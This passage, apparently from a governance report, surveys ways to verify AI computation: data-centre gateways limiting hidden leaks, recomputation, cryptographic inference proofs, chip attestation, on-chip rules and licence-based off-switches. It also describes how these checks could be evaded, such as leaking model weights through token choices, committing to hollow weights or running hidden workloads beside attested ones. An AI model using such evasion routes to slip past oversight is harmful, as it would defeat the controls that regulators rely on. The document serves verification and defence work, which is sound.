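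The two sides therefore generate random numbers together. Each side's device picks a random number and commits to it, and the devices reveal their numbers only after both have committed. The gateway combines the two numbers bit by bit, and the result is random as long as at least one side chose honestly. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait, and both devices can check that the warden used the right ones.

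A packet's departure time can also carry information, so the gateway holds packets briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule. It also generates a new light signal, which removes anything hidden in the original one.

A hash processor then hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, on a separate fibre. The groups must be large enough that the Verifier can't guess their contents. If each hash covered a single token, the Verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess up to about seven tokens of plausible text in a month, so they suggest at least ten tokens per hash.

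A passive splitter on the hash fibre gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives. The Prover knows the traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and would notice anything extra. The Prover also controls a second re-timing stage, which prevents the hash processor from signalling through the timing of the hashes. Another splitter after that stage lets the Verifier's equipment check that the Prover has not altered the hashes.

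Whichever side distrusts a processor can check its output. Both sides still have to trust the splitters and the optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, but these are simple optical parts with no software. Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway this way partly because it is hard to prove to a rival that a chip contains no hidden circuits.

Storage would cost relatively little. For 100,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens per second each, the Verifier would keep about 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the Prover about 1,260 petabytes of records. At early 2026 prices, the drives for the Prover's records would cost about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The Prover's figure assumes very wasteful packaging, with about 200 bytes per token.

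### What could still get out

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Each token from the Qwen model can carry at most about 17 bits, and 0.5% of this is roughly 0.1 bits. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could therefore leak up to 40 megabits per second. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would leak completely in under three days.

This is the worst case, with every GPU fully occupied and the Prover in control of every answer. At 0.03 bits per token, a rate that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' alarm did not detect, the Prover could send out about 12 megabits per second, and the same model would take a little over a week to leave. Their tests covered only 250 answers at a time, though, and longer monitoring might catch it. Exact re-runs would close most of this channel, so the gateway needs them if the aim is to stop a whole model from leaving.

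Cankaya and colleagues estimate that responses that break off partway could leak about 1 kilobit a day, far too little to carry a model. But a hidden computation might need to send out only a short answer, such as a password or a yes or no. The gateway can't prevent this, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest combining it with checks on how much computing the machines are doing. The design also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, since users' prompts can contain almost anything.

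The design assumes physical monitoring, which would have to detect stray cables and hidden transmitters and guard against signals sent through radio emissions or the power lines. Because the Prover controls the building, this may be a much bigger job than building the gateway.

The two sides also need a secure place to re-run the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side bring computers it trusts. Both sets of computers would repeat the work, and the two sides would compare the results before releasing them in a controlled form. Exact re-runs matter here too, because otherwise the results could differ and cause a dispute even if neither side cheated.

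This facility is the least minimal part of the minimal approach, because re-running a large model takes accelerators and a great deal of software, which neither side can inspect line by line. One way to reduce the problem is to give the accelerator the inputs but not the Prover's claimed result. A much smaller device, which engineers could check thoroughly, then compares the accelerator's result with the claimed one. A compromised accelerator could still give a wrong result, but it couldn't copy the claimed one. Cryptographic proofs might eventually remove the need for the facility, though they currently take far more computation than a re-run.

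### What engineers have built

Cankaya and colleagues had only simulated the gateway in software when they published the design. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. The separate parts have better precedents. Other researchers have built active wardens that run at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to record the exact timing of its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts.

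Amodo's pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation, should provide a fuller test. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) notes that Amodo's method can't find training in hidden data centres and depends on the goodwill of the company under inspection. That dependence need not defeat the method because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, just as nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that obstructs them is hiding something.

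Amodo has also published a first test of memory wipes, one of the additional safeguards in Cankaya's full working paper. The Verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and too quickly to have fetched them from elsewhere, it has little memory left for a hidden model.

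## Checking by cryptographic proof

To re-run a company's work, the Verifier needs the weights or a shared facility that can use them, which may be hard to negotiate because companies guard their weights closely. With a cryptographic proof, the weights stay where they are. The company does extra computation for a reply to produce a file that anyone can check on an ordinary processor. The Verifier has to trust the checking program and some mathematical assumptions, but not the company's machines or the firm that made its chips. Attestation takes far less computation but requires trusting the chip maker. The main public example of cryptographic proof is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026.

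### How a short check can replace a long computation

Checking a multiplication of two tables of numbers, the bulk of a model's work, can be much quicker than doing it. Suppose the Prover claims that A × B = C, where each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Working out the product in the ordinary way takes 10¹² multiplications. In a method called Freivalds' algorithm, the Verifier picks a row r of 10,000 random numbers and tests whether

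(r × A) × B = r × C.

This takes three products of a row and a table, or about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. If C contains an error, the two sides differ unless the random numbers cancel it. In whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p, the chance that they do is at most 1/p, which is negligible for a prime near two billion.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea for models whose weights are public. The server does the multiplications, and the user's computer checks them and does the smaller remaining steps. With a 400-billion-weight Llama 4 model, a laptop without a separate graphics card received 7 to 15 checked tokens per second, and the server did almost no extra work. But the method needs preparatory calculations on the public weights, so it doesn't suit a company that keeps its weights secret.

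Such a company first has to commit to its weights. In a typical scheme from the hash-based family, which includes FlashProve, it encodes the weights so that changing one of them would alter a large share of the encoded file. It also mixes in random numbers, then hashes the result and publishes the hash as the model's fingerprint. For each reply, it commits in a similar way to the intermediate results of the computation. It then reveals the encoded data at a few random positions, along with sums that must agree if each step follows from the one before. Because of the encoding, even one wrong step disturbs so many positions that a modest number of checks will almost certainly find it. The random numbers prevent the revealed values from exposing the weights.

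The Prover derives the positions by hashing everything it has committed to, so the Verifier need not be online to choose them. A dishonest Prover could still try different versions in private until the positions missed its errors. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent follow-up to Anthropic's system, allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. If half of the computation is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of the 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is at most 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in two trillion.

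A proof system of this kind needs three properties. Completeness means an honest Prover can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a Prover making a false claim cannot produce one, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Cryptographers establish zero knowledge by showing that someone without the weights could make files that look just like real proofs if allowed to set the random challenges in advance.

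### What FlashProve can do

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says users might want such proofs because a routing service may secretly substitute a cheaper model or an attacker may tamper with the reply. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers also have a reason to want them, because the same check would expose an insider who altered a model in service. The end-to-end argument works best when the party at the end wants the property, as it does here.

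The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has about 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. (The Yale system described above, also called FlashProve, is a different system.) The test used a version with 4-bit weights, run entirely in whole-number arithmetic. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one Nvidia H100 accelerator produced proofs at about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 MB, and checking it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

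Proving has higher total throughput when requests are batched. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives about 111 tokens per second across a batch of 24 requests and 17 for a single request. At these rates, a user would wait about a minute for a proof made alone but nearly four minutes for one made in a batch.

Proving took 70 to 95 times as much accelerator time as running the model with vLLM, a widely used inference program. Ticong specifies in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison is with processing prompts. Writing a reply takes more accelerator time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead should be lower for a service that writes long replies. Proving every token of the reply instead of just one did not measurably change the speed.

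Earlier systems were much slower or handled much smaller models. Most of the older figures below come from Song's survey. The zkPyTorch figure comes from Polyhedra (2025), which built zkPyTorch, and the VerInf figure comes from Anthropic's technical report, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| System | Model | Reported proving time |
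|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million weights | 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processor cores |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one A100 accelerator |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | About 150 seconds per token on one processor core |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
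| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 |

The systems did not all prove the same amount of work, so only large differences are meaningful. The gap between VerInf and FlashProve is more than 5,000-fold, though the hardware may have differed. The start-up Attestable has reported 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's system handles 16,000 tokens at a time.

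FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is far too short for most real conversations. Infobae also reports that the model must be a mixture of experts and that its architecture is visible, though its weights are not. Proving time might leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later work. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as calling the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

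### Which parts the Lean proofs cover

Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They also show that a slow reference verifier, written in Lean, accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers.

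Most people would use a faster verifier written in C++, which has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slower one on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. A cautious regulator could avoid relying on the C++ code by running the slower verifier on disputed proofs, but would still have to read the Lean definitions.

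The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee either. If the verifier is sound, a bug in that program can't make a false claim pass, but it might expose the weights, so the company has more to lose from it than the Verifier does. Song adds that the Lean work proves zero knowledge for single requests but not yet for batches, which FlashProve needs to reach its reported speed.

Machine-checked theorems also depend on their premises. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) describes how one of FlashProve's developers used Claude to formalise a related proof system, whose thirty pages of new arguments had not been peer reviewed. The exercise gave strong evidence that the theorems followed from their stated assumptions, but it did not establish whether those assumptions hold.

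### Whole numbers and ordinary inference

FlashProve's proof applies to a whole-number version of the model, while commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports that all 192 stored replies it tested from ordinary floating-point inference contained at least one token that differed from the whole-number model's top-ranked token. An honest company that served its model in the usual way would therefore fail a strict check.

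The company could serve the whole-number version to its customers so that the replies would match. FlashProve would also require the company to choose tokens without randomness. Alternatively, the Verifier could accept tokens that the model ranked close to the top. Ticong notes that a proof under this looser rule no longer establishes how the text was produced, so another model might have written it. The fingerprints that Karvonen and colleagues tested have the same weakness.

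Song tries to prove ordinary floating-point inference directly. The service runs unchanged and records its intermediate values. Afterwards, the Prover picks random blocks of the computation and proves that each result lies within the rounding error expected for that step. Because each block starts from the recorded inputs, small errors do not build up from one block to the next. Across about 1.85 million blocks from five models, this test rejected no honest result.

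In exchange, the guarantee is looser, because under the default settings a company could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples per reply instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song's fastest complete proof, which used fewer samples, took about 450 seconds of accelerator time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Song has not yet produced a complete proof that keeps the weights secret for a model with 30 billion weights or more.

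### Proving one request in a thousand

A company could use less accelerator time by proving only a random sample of its replies. If proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times as much accelerator time as generating it, proving 0.1% of replies adds 7% to 9.5% to the total.

For a service that handled a billion requests of 1,024 tokens a day, this would mean a million proofs a day. Generating them at about 9 seconds each would keep a little over 100 H100s busy around the clock. The proofs would take up about 19 terabytes a day, and checking them would occupy about 240 processor threads. The service would need a new commitment roughly every 16 days.

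By the sampling formula for re-runs, a company that falsified 3,000 replies would have a 95% chance of being caught, however many honest replies it also sent. With 100 false replies, the chance would be about 10%, and with one, 0.1%. Sampling is enough to catch a company that routes customers to a cheaper model to save money, because even 1% of a billion daily requests is 10 million false replies. When a single reply matters, as it might in a safety test or a legal dispute, sampling is not enough, but the parties could agree to require a cryptographic proof of that reply.

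As with re-runs, the company has to commit to its replies first, and a missing proof has to count as a failure. The company also can't draw the sample itself. Song describes an earlier system in which the Prover derived the sample from its own data and could redraw it in 12.5 milliseconds. That system therefore needs random numbers from outside.

### Assumptions after the 2026 results

A proof ties a reply to a fingerprint, and somebody the Verifier trusts has to confirm which model the fingerprint belongs to. Otherwise, a company could publish the fingerprint of a cheap model under an expensive model's name. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which the company commits to weights that are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern, so that a nominally huge model needs very little computation. If an evaluator has tested the model behind that fingerprint, the company gains little from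 the attack, because the test results would describe the hollow model.

The cryptography depends mainly on hash functions. It must be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, since a Prover who could do this might change its data after committing to it. Security proofs for such schemes usually also treat the hash function as if its outputs were random, which is not exactly true of any real function.

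In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Hash-based proofs do not rely on that hypothesis, but an attacker could write the search for two inputs with the same hash as a 3-SAT problem. For a standard hash function, the problem would have tens of thousands of variables. With 50,000 variables, even an algorithm that took only 2^√n steps would need about 2²²⁴ steps, far more than the roughly 2¹²⁸ needed for an ordinary search for a match in a 256-bit hash. The refutation therefore doesn't break these hash functions by itself, but a much faster algorithm might, so cryptographers have to track the actual running times of 3-SAT algorithms.

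In July, Willison (2026) described how Anthropic's researchers had also used Claude Mythos to find flaws in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the cipher AES. Neither result had a practical effect on systems in use. As Anthropic notes, HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers, but a new mathematical attack still weakened it. Anthropic also claims that FlashProve resists quantum computers, but this would not protect it from a new attack on its hash function.

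If such an attack broke soundness, companies could forge proofs from then on, and Verifiers would have to move to a new scheme. If it broke zero knowledge, anyone who had kept old proofs might be able to use them to extract information about the weights, and the company could not take those proofs back.

### Other work on the same machines

FlashProve's proof covers only the tokens that the Prover includes, and even a complete proof covers only one reply. It doesn't cover safeguards outside the weights, such as filters. Song also notes that systems of this kind do not handle the hidden instructions that many companies place before a user's question.

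A proof also does not identify the machine that did the work. Song's version shows that the company holds a valid record of the computation, which it could have made anywhere and at any time before submitting the proof. According to Razzaq, Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs to confirm that hardware is serving inference, in support of rules on the pace of AI development. Proofs alone would not be enough for this, because even a proof of every reply does not rule out training on other machines.

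Proofs would be more useful for this purpose if a gateway recorded all outgoing traffic. The company could then produce proofs for a random sample of the recorded replies, so a shared facility would not need to re-run them. If the model also chose its tokens without randomness, the proofs would limit hidden messages about as tightly as exact re-runs do. The Verifier would still need other evidence about work whose results never left the building.

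Proofs of training are much less advanced. Earlier zero-knowledge systems have proved, at most, fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. If proving a full training run had FlashProve's overhead, a run on 10,000 accelerators would need at least 700,000 more for the same period. Training also changes the weights at every step, so a single commitment can't be reused for millions of proofs. At 39 minutes per commitment, one H100 would need more than seven years to commit to the weights at 100,000 steps.

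A developer could instead save an ordinary hash after each step and prove a random sample of the steps. That might bring the overhead down to a few percent, but a short stretch of forbidden training could fall between the sampled steps. Even a proof of every step would cover only the run the developer had declared.

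## Building attestation and rules into the chip

A company can leave a training run out of its declarations, but the run still needs accelerators. The main attraction of building the guarantee into the chip is that it could cover every job, declared or not. The best-developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which would check claims about a chip's work and could also block work that breaks a rule. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out the idea in 2024, when Ammann and Dalrymple worked at ARIA, a British government research funding agency.

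### The case for the chip

Training a leading model takes a huge number of accelerators, and only a few firms can make them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the accelerator as a natural place to build in rules. If those few firms built a mechanism into their products, it would eventually reach almost every company able to train such a model.

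A rule in the chip could also block a prohibited computation before it ran, whereas a regulator who relies on records or inspections learns of a violation afterwards and then has to punish it. Petrie and colleagues think blocking violations in advance would be particularly valuable if AI became so powerful that a single violation could do irreversible damage or leave nobody able to punish the violator.

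Advocates of on-chip rules also argue that this approach would protect privacy. Companies within one country might accept a cloud provider as a trusted intermediary, but rival states may have no third party that both would allow to inspect their AI programmes closely. A chip could check the work where it runs and report only whether it followed the rule, keeping the code, data and weights private. The American think tank IFP compares this to the odometer, which let people selling used cars prove how far the cars had been driven.

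*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further, arguing that without verification in hardware, the other layers rest on an unverifiable foundation. That seems too strong, because recomputation and cryptographic proofs can check declared work on machines the Verifier does not trust. But neither method accounts for undeclared work whose results stay in the building, and neither can stop a computation.

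### How a chip reports what it is running

Attestation starts from a root of trust, the part of a system that people have to trust because nothing beneath it can check it. In an accelerator or server processor, this is a secret key and a small piece of start-up code that the owner cannot change. As in the data-centre example, the chip records a hash of each stage of software as the machine starts, then signs the result together with the Verifier's random number.

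In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) explains that the key the manufacturer fuses into the chip certifies a separate attestation key, which signs the reports. The Verifier therefore follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key back to the manufacturer's root key. The report also lists the firmware versions, so the Verifier can reject those with known security holes.

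The hashes go into a protected register. Software cannot simply write the expected value there, because the chip calculates each update as

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage).

Measured boot records the software a chip loads as it starts up, but does not stop unapproved software from running. If a company inserted its own program between two approved stages, the final recorded value would not match the expected one, and no later program could correct it. Many chips also have secure boot, which prevents them from running firmware without the manufacturer's signature.

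The Verifier also needs a reason to approve the software behind the expected value. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that the hash is meaningful only when someone ties it to something like an audit. Ideally, the developer publishes the source code and specifies the exact version of every tool and library, so that anyone can rebuild the program and get the same hash. This is harder for an AI company, whose serving software is usually complex and secret.

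The Verifier can check reports without trusting whoever collects them. Lucid Computing, a start-up that builds verification tools, explains in *Independent Attestation Verification* how its customers can download a signed report, with its certificates and software hashes, and check it against the chip makers' own records. This check still requires trust in the chip makers, because anyone who obtained a chip's key, or could certify a new one, could produce valid reports for any software without having the chip. Gloria Z considers this trust the hardest part of the scheme to accept, since a few firms such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia control the certificates.

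### What current accelerators attest, and what they leave out

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) combine attestation with encrypted memory. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, a TEE encrypts data before storing it and decrypts it only for computation, which protects the data even if an attacker controls the operating system. Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, so developers can use mostly ordinary software. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services this way.

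Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the accelerator, which has its own key and measures its own firmware. Software in the protected virtual machine can check the accelerator's report and pass it on along with its own report. The main processor and the accelerator encrypt data sent between them. Chutes' *i built an open source tee stack for confidential gpu compute* explains that a report from the main processor alone is not enough, because the host could still read weights and user data in the accelerator's memory.

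Scale has been a serious limitation of these protections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reported in April, based on older sources, that they did not yet work across several accelerators. Chutes has since described a system that detects the accelerators in a server and the fast NVLink connections between them, then selects a suitable protected mode. This is progress for serving models, but a single server is still far smaller than a training cluster with thousands of accelerators.

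A report from such a system normally covers the chips, their firmware and the software launched on them. Designers can add the model weights, the code of the safety checks, the surrounding software and the policy settings. Lucid Computing's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* lists the weights among the items its system measures.

Leaving something out of the measurement can make the report misleading without breaking any cryptography. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this risk in its audit of WhatsApp's design, because settings passed to a program when it starts can change what it does. If the system hashes the weights and then rounds them to save memory, as the hospital's hosting company did, the report describes the original weights rather than the rounded ones in use. Gloria Z also warns against hashing the weights without fixing how they are arranged. The same 20,000 numbers could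 fill a table of 100 rows by 200 columns or one of 200 by 100, and the two tables would behave differently despite having the same hash.

Even a complete measurement covers only one virtual machine. The company could start another on the same hardware with an unapproved model, and because TEEs isolate virtual machines from each other, the approved one could not detect it. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the company diverts 1% of this capacity, the hidden work takes about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in one proposed treaty. During that time, the data centre could keep producing valid reports about its approved work.

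Performance counters, which record how much work a chip does, could help the Verifier find the missing 1%. But they can leak secrets from a TEE, so designers would have to give the Verifier enough detail to detect hidden work without exposing the declared work.

Lucid Computing is testing whether several kinds of evidence can make up for each other's gaps. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100s each. The project covers claims about where the machines are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded. TEEs provide the evidence for the claim about the model.

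The other evidence comes from added hardware. A control module built on a reprogrammable chip starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs readings of the power supply. A programmable network card restricts and measures the traffic. Another machine compares all this evidence with a signed description of the job and issues a receipt, which it links to earlier receipts by hashes so that nobody can remove one undetected.

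The host institute will try to break the system, including by replacing the firmware, forging attestations and falsifying the power readings. It sets its own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance, and the agreement requires publication even if the attacks succeed. Lucid says the system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 accelerators. Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%, which would not be accurate enough on its own to reveal the 1% in Gloria Z's example.

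### A guarantee processor on the data path

TEEs can make a company's records harder to falsify, but they don't stop it from running other software unchecked. A FlexHEG would address this by giving a separate guarantee processor control over the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor could read, encrypt or block this traffic. The Verifier would then have less need to trust the accelerator's internal design, which its manufacturer normally keeps secret.

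The closer the interlock is to the accelerator, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring accelerators over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over the slower connection to the rest of the system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. At that rate, encrypting all the memory traffic would need computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's capacity, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the slower connection.

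They suggest putting the interlock in the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Other firms could make such a card and add it to existing designs, and Amazon already uses its own network cards to enforce security boundaries in its cloud. But in some of Nvidia's current racks, 72 accelerators can exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card. The guarantee processor would therefore need another source of information about work inside the rack, such as direct access to the accelerators' memory.

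To check a rule, the guarantee processor needs to work out what the accelerator is doing. The developer could declare each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and the guarantee processor could repeat a random part of it and compare the results. The data would not have to leave the machine for this small-scale recomputation. Repeating all the work of one of the 192 cores on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power, which is a lot for a processor that should be small and simple.

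The records also grow quickly. If each accelerator produces 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, a cluster of 100,000 produces a gigabyte per second, which is too much to copy to every guarantee processor. The processors would have to split the analysis among themselves or keep a short summary of the data the rule requires.

A secure enclosure would protect the accelerator and guarantee processor from physical interference. For verification alone, a tamper-evident enclosure could be enough, because an inspector who finds it broken has evidence of a violation. For enforcement, the enclosure must also disable the accelerator before anyone can get past the rules, because the owner might accept being caught. Petrie and Aarne consider doing this with a voltage surge, thousands of tiny built-in fuses or a small amount of material that burns the chip. They concede that states can probably defeat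 the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is uncertain.

Cooling adds to the difficulty, since the enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving a way in. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but replacing a failed accelerator without breaking the seal would be harder.

### Rules that several parties can change

The guarantee processor would run open-source firmware, so every party could inspect the rules. It would accept an update only if at least k of n authorised parties had signed it. For example, if five governments held keys and four signatures were required, no single government could change the rules or block a change.

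Rules could limit how much computation goes into a model or require a developer to use approved training data. They could also keep a new model's weights encrypted until the model passes certain tests.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could be designed to stop working unless their owners installed an update every few months, such as every three. Owners could reasonably fear that each update would be stricter than the last. As a safeguard, the chip could always let them return to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size.

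*flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes a bargain between the chip's owner and the governing authority. The owner should be able to trust the chip never to leak data or alter a computation, whatever updates it receives. The authority should be able to trust the chip to block forbidden computations, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. The authority may restrict the chip only under rules it has disclosed.

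Dalrymple would allow updates about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an emergency. The chips could receive them over a link that lets data in but not out, so the authority could not use it for spying. At that pace, owners would have very little time to examine a new rule, so the limits that earlier rules place on changes would matter a great deal. Dalrymple suggests that an update could also permanently rule out certain kinds of restriction, to reassure owners about later updates.

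### Counting the operations behind a model

A FlexHEG might, for example, enforce a limit on training compute across many accelerators. A company with its own data centre could try to evade the limit by claiming to use 80% of its machines for inference while using them all for one training run, or by presenting parts of a long run as separate projects. Petrie and Aarne would therefore attach the count of operations to the data, so that any set of weights carried a record of all the operations that might have contributed to it.

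The procedure is as follows:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. The interlock gives the accelerator a new session number and sets its count to zero. As the accelerator works, the count rises.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its log, which lists the counts of every accelerator that could have influenced the data.
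4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher number.

The total for a piece of data is the sum of the entries in its log. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. If each accelerator kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each accelerator, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. If A then performs another 500, its total rises to 3,500, while B's stays at 3,000 until A sends it something new.

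Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for a cluster of a million accelerators would need roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to transfers of several gigabytes. The log could be a burden for shorter and more frequent messages, but some machines could summarise the counts for a group of accelerators.

The interlock must also account for work the accelerator does during a transfer, since this might affect the later part of the message. It could log an allowance for this work in advance and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it.

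The main loophole is data from outside the cluster. A company could save its weights just before reaching the limit, turn the machines off, and load the weights again as if they were ordinary training data. If the weights carried a signed log from the earlier run, the interlock could continue from the old count. For data without a log, Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's confirmation of where it came from or a long delay.

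With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take about two and a half years. This would slow a determined company but not stop it. The chips could accept small amounts of unexplained data without delay if they kept a running total of it.

The count can be too high because it includes everything an accelerator has done since it last started, since any of that work might have affected the result. A company that uses the same machines for serving and training would have to restart them between jobs to avoid counting its customers' requests as training. The count can also be too low because it can miss work that leads to no message, such as failed attempts to write training examples. More importantly, the method depends on each interlock having an accurate count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest several sources for this count, including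 performance counters and power use, but their example assumes that one of them works.

### Licences and meters

A much simpler mechanism could limit how long a chip works without examining what it does. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each accelerator. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as part of the circuitry that adds numbers or directs data. The block's usage allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation.

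To increase its allowance, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before raising the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function. The authoriser doesn't have to send a shutdown signal, which couldn't reliably reach a chip hidden in a shielded room.

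The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. The block contains only the authoriser's public key, so examining it reveals no secret to steal. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and repeat this for each chip. Petrie aims to protect against the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so breaking into a few would not defeat the design.

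The signature check accounts for most of a block's circuitry. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers the budget tight, because the blocks would also need protection against attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage. But even if this protection tripled the blocks' size, they would take up only 1.5% of the chip.

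Thousands of copies don't help if they all share the same flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs, some of which would not rely on cryptography. In one of them, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must contain the 50 bits that the block specifies. After five years, an attacker who had kept every licence could know about half of the secret. Guessing the rest of a new licence would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second. A stolen signing key is a greater danger for the main design, because it would unlock every chip that accepts it. Requiring signatures from several parties, or using different keys for different batches, would reduce this risk.

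A security block is close to a minimal mechanism, since it does one simple thing and engineers could inspect it thoroughly. But it can't distinguish inference from training, so the authoriser would need other evidence before renewing a licence. *Resourced Authority* proposes letting the people affected by an AI agent decide how much computation its licence allows, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise. The chip would enforce the limit they chose, but it would also enforce a limit set by anyone else who held the signing key.

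### Reusing what chips already have

The cheapest option is to adapt features that accelerators already contain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides a licensing system into licences, meters and a way to slow the chip down. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts FLOP, memory use and the traffic over its connections, so engineers would mainly have to add a limit that depends on a licence. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor functions, is a commercial precedent.

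Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would do much of this through firmware. The H100 appears to have the most important security features the design needs, including secure boot and protection against reinstalling old firmware, though Nvidia's public documentation is limited. Owners might still stockpile licences to use after the authoriser stopped issuing them. The authoriser could make this harder by issuing new licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip had used its previous ones.

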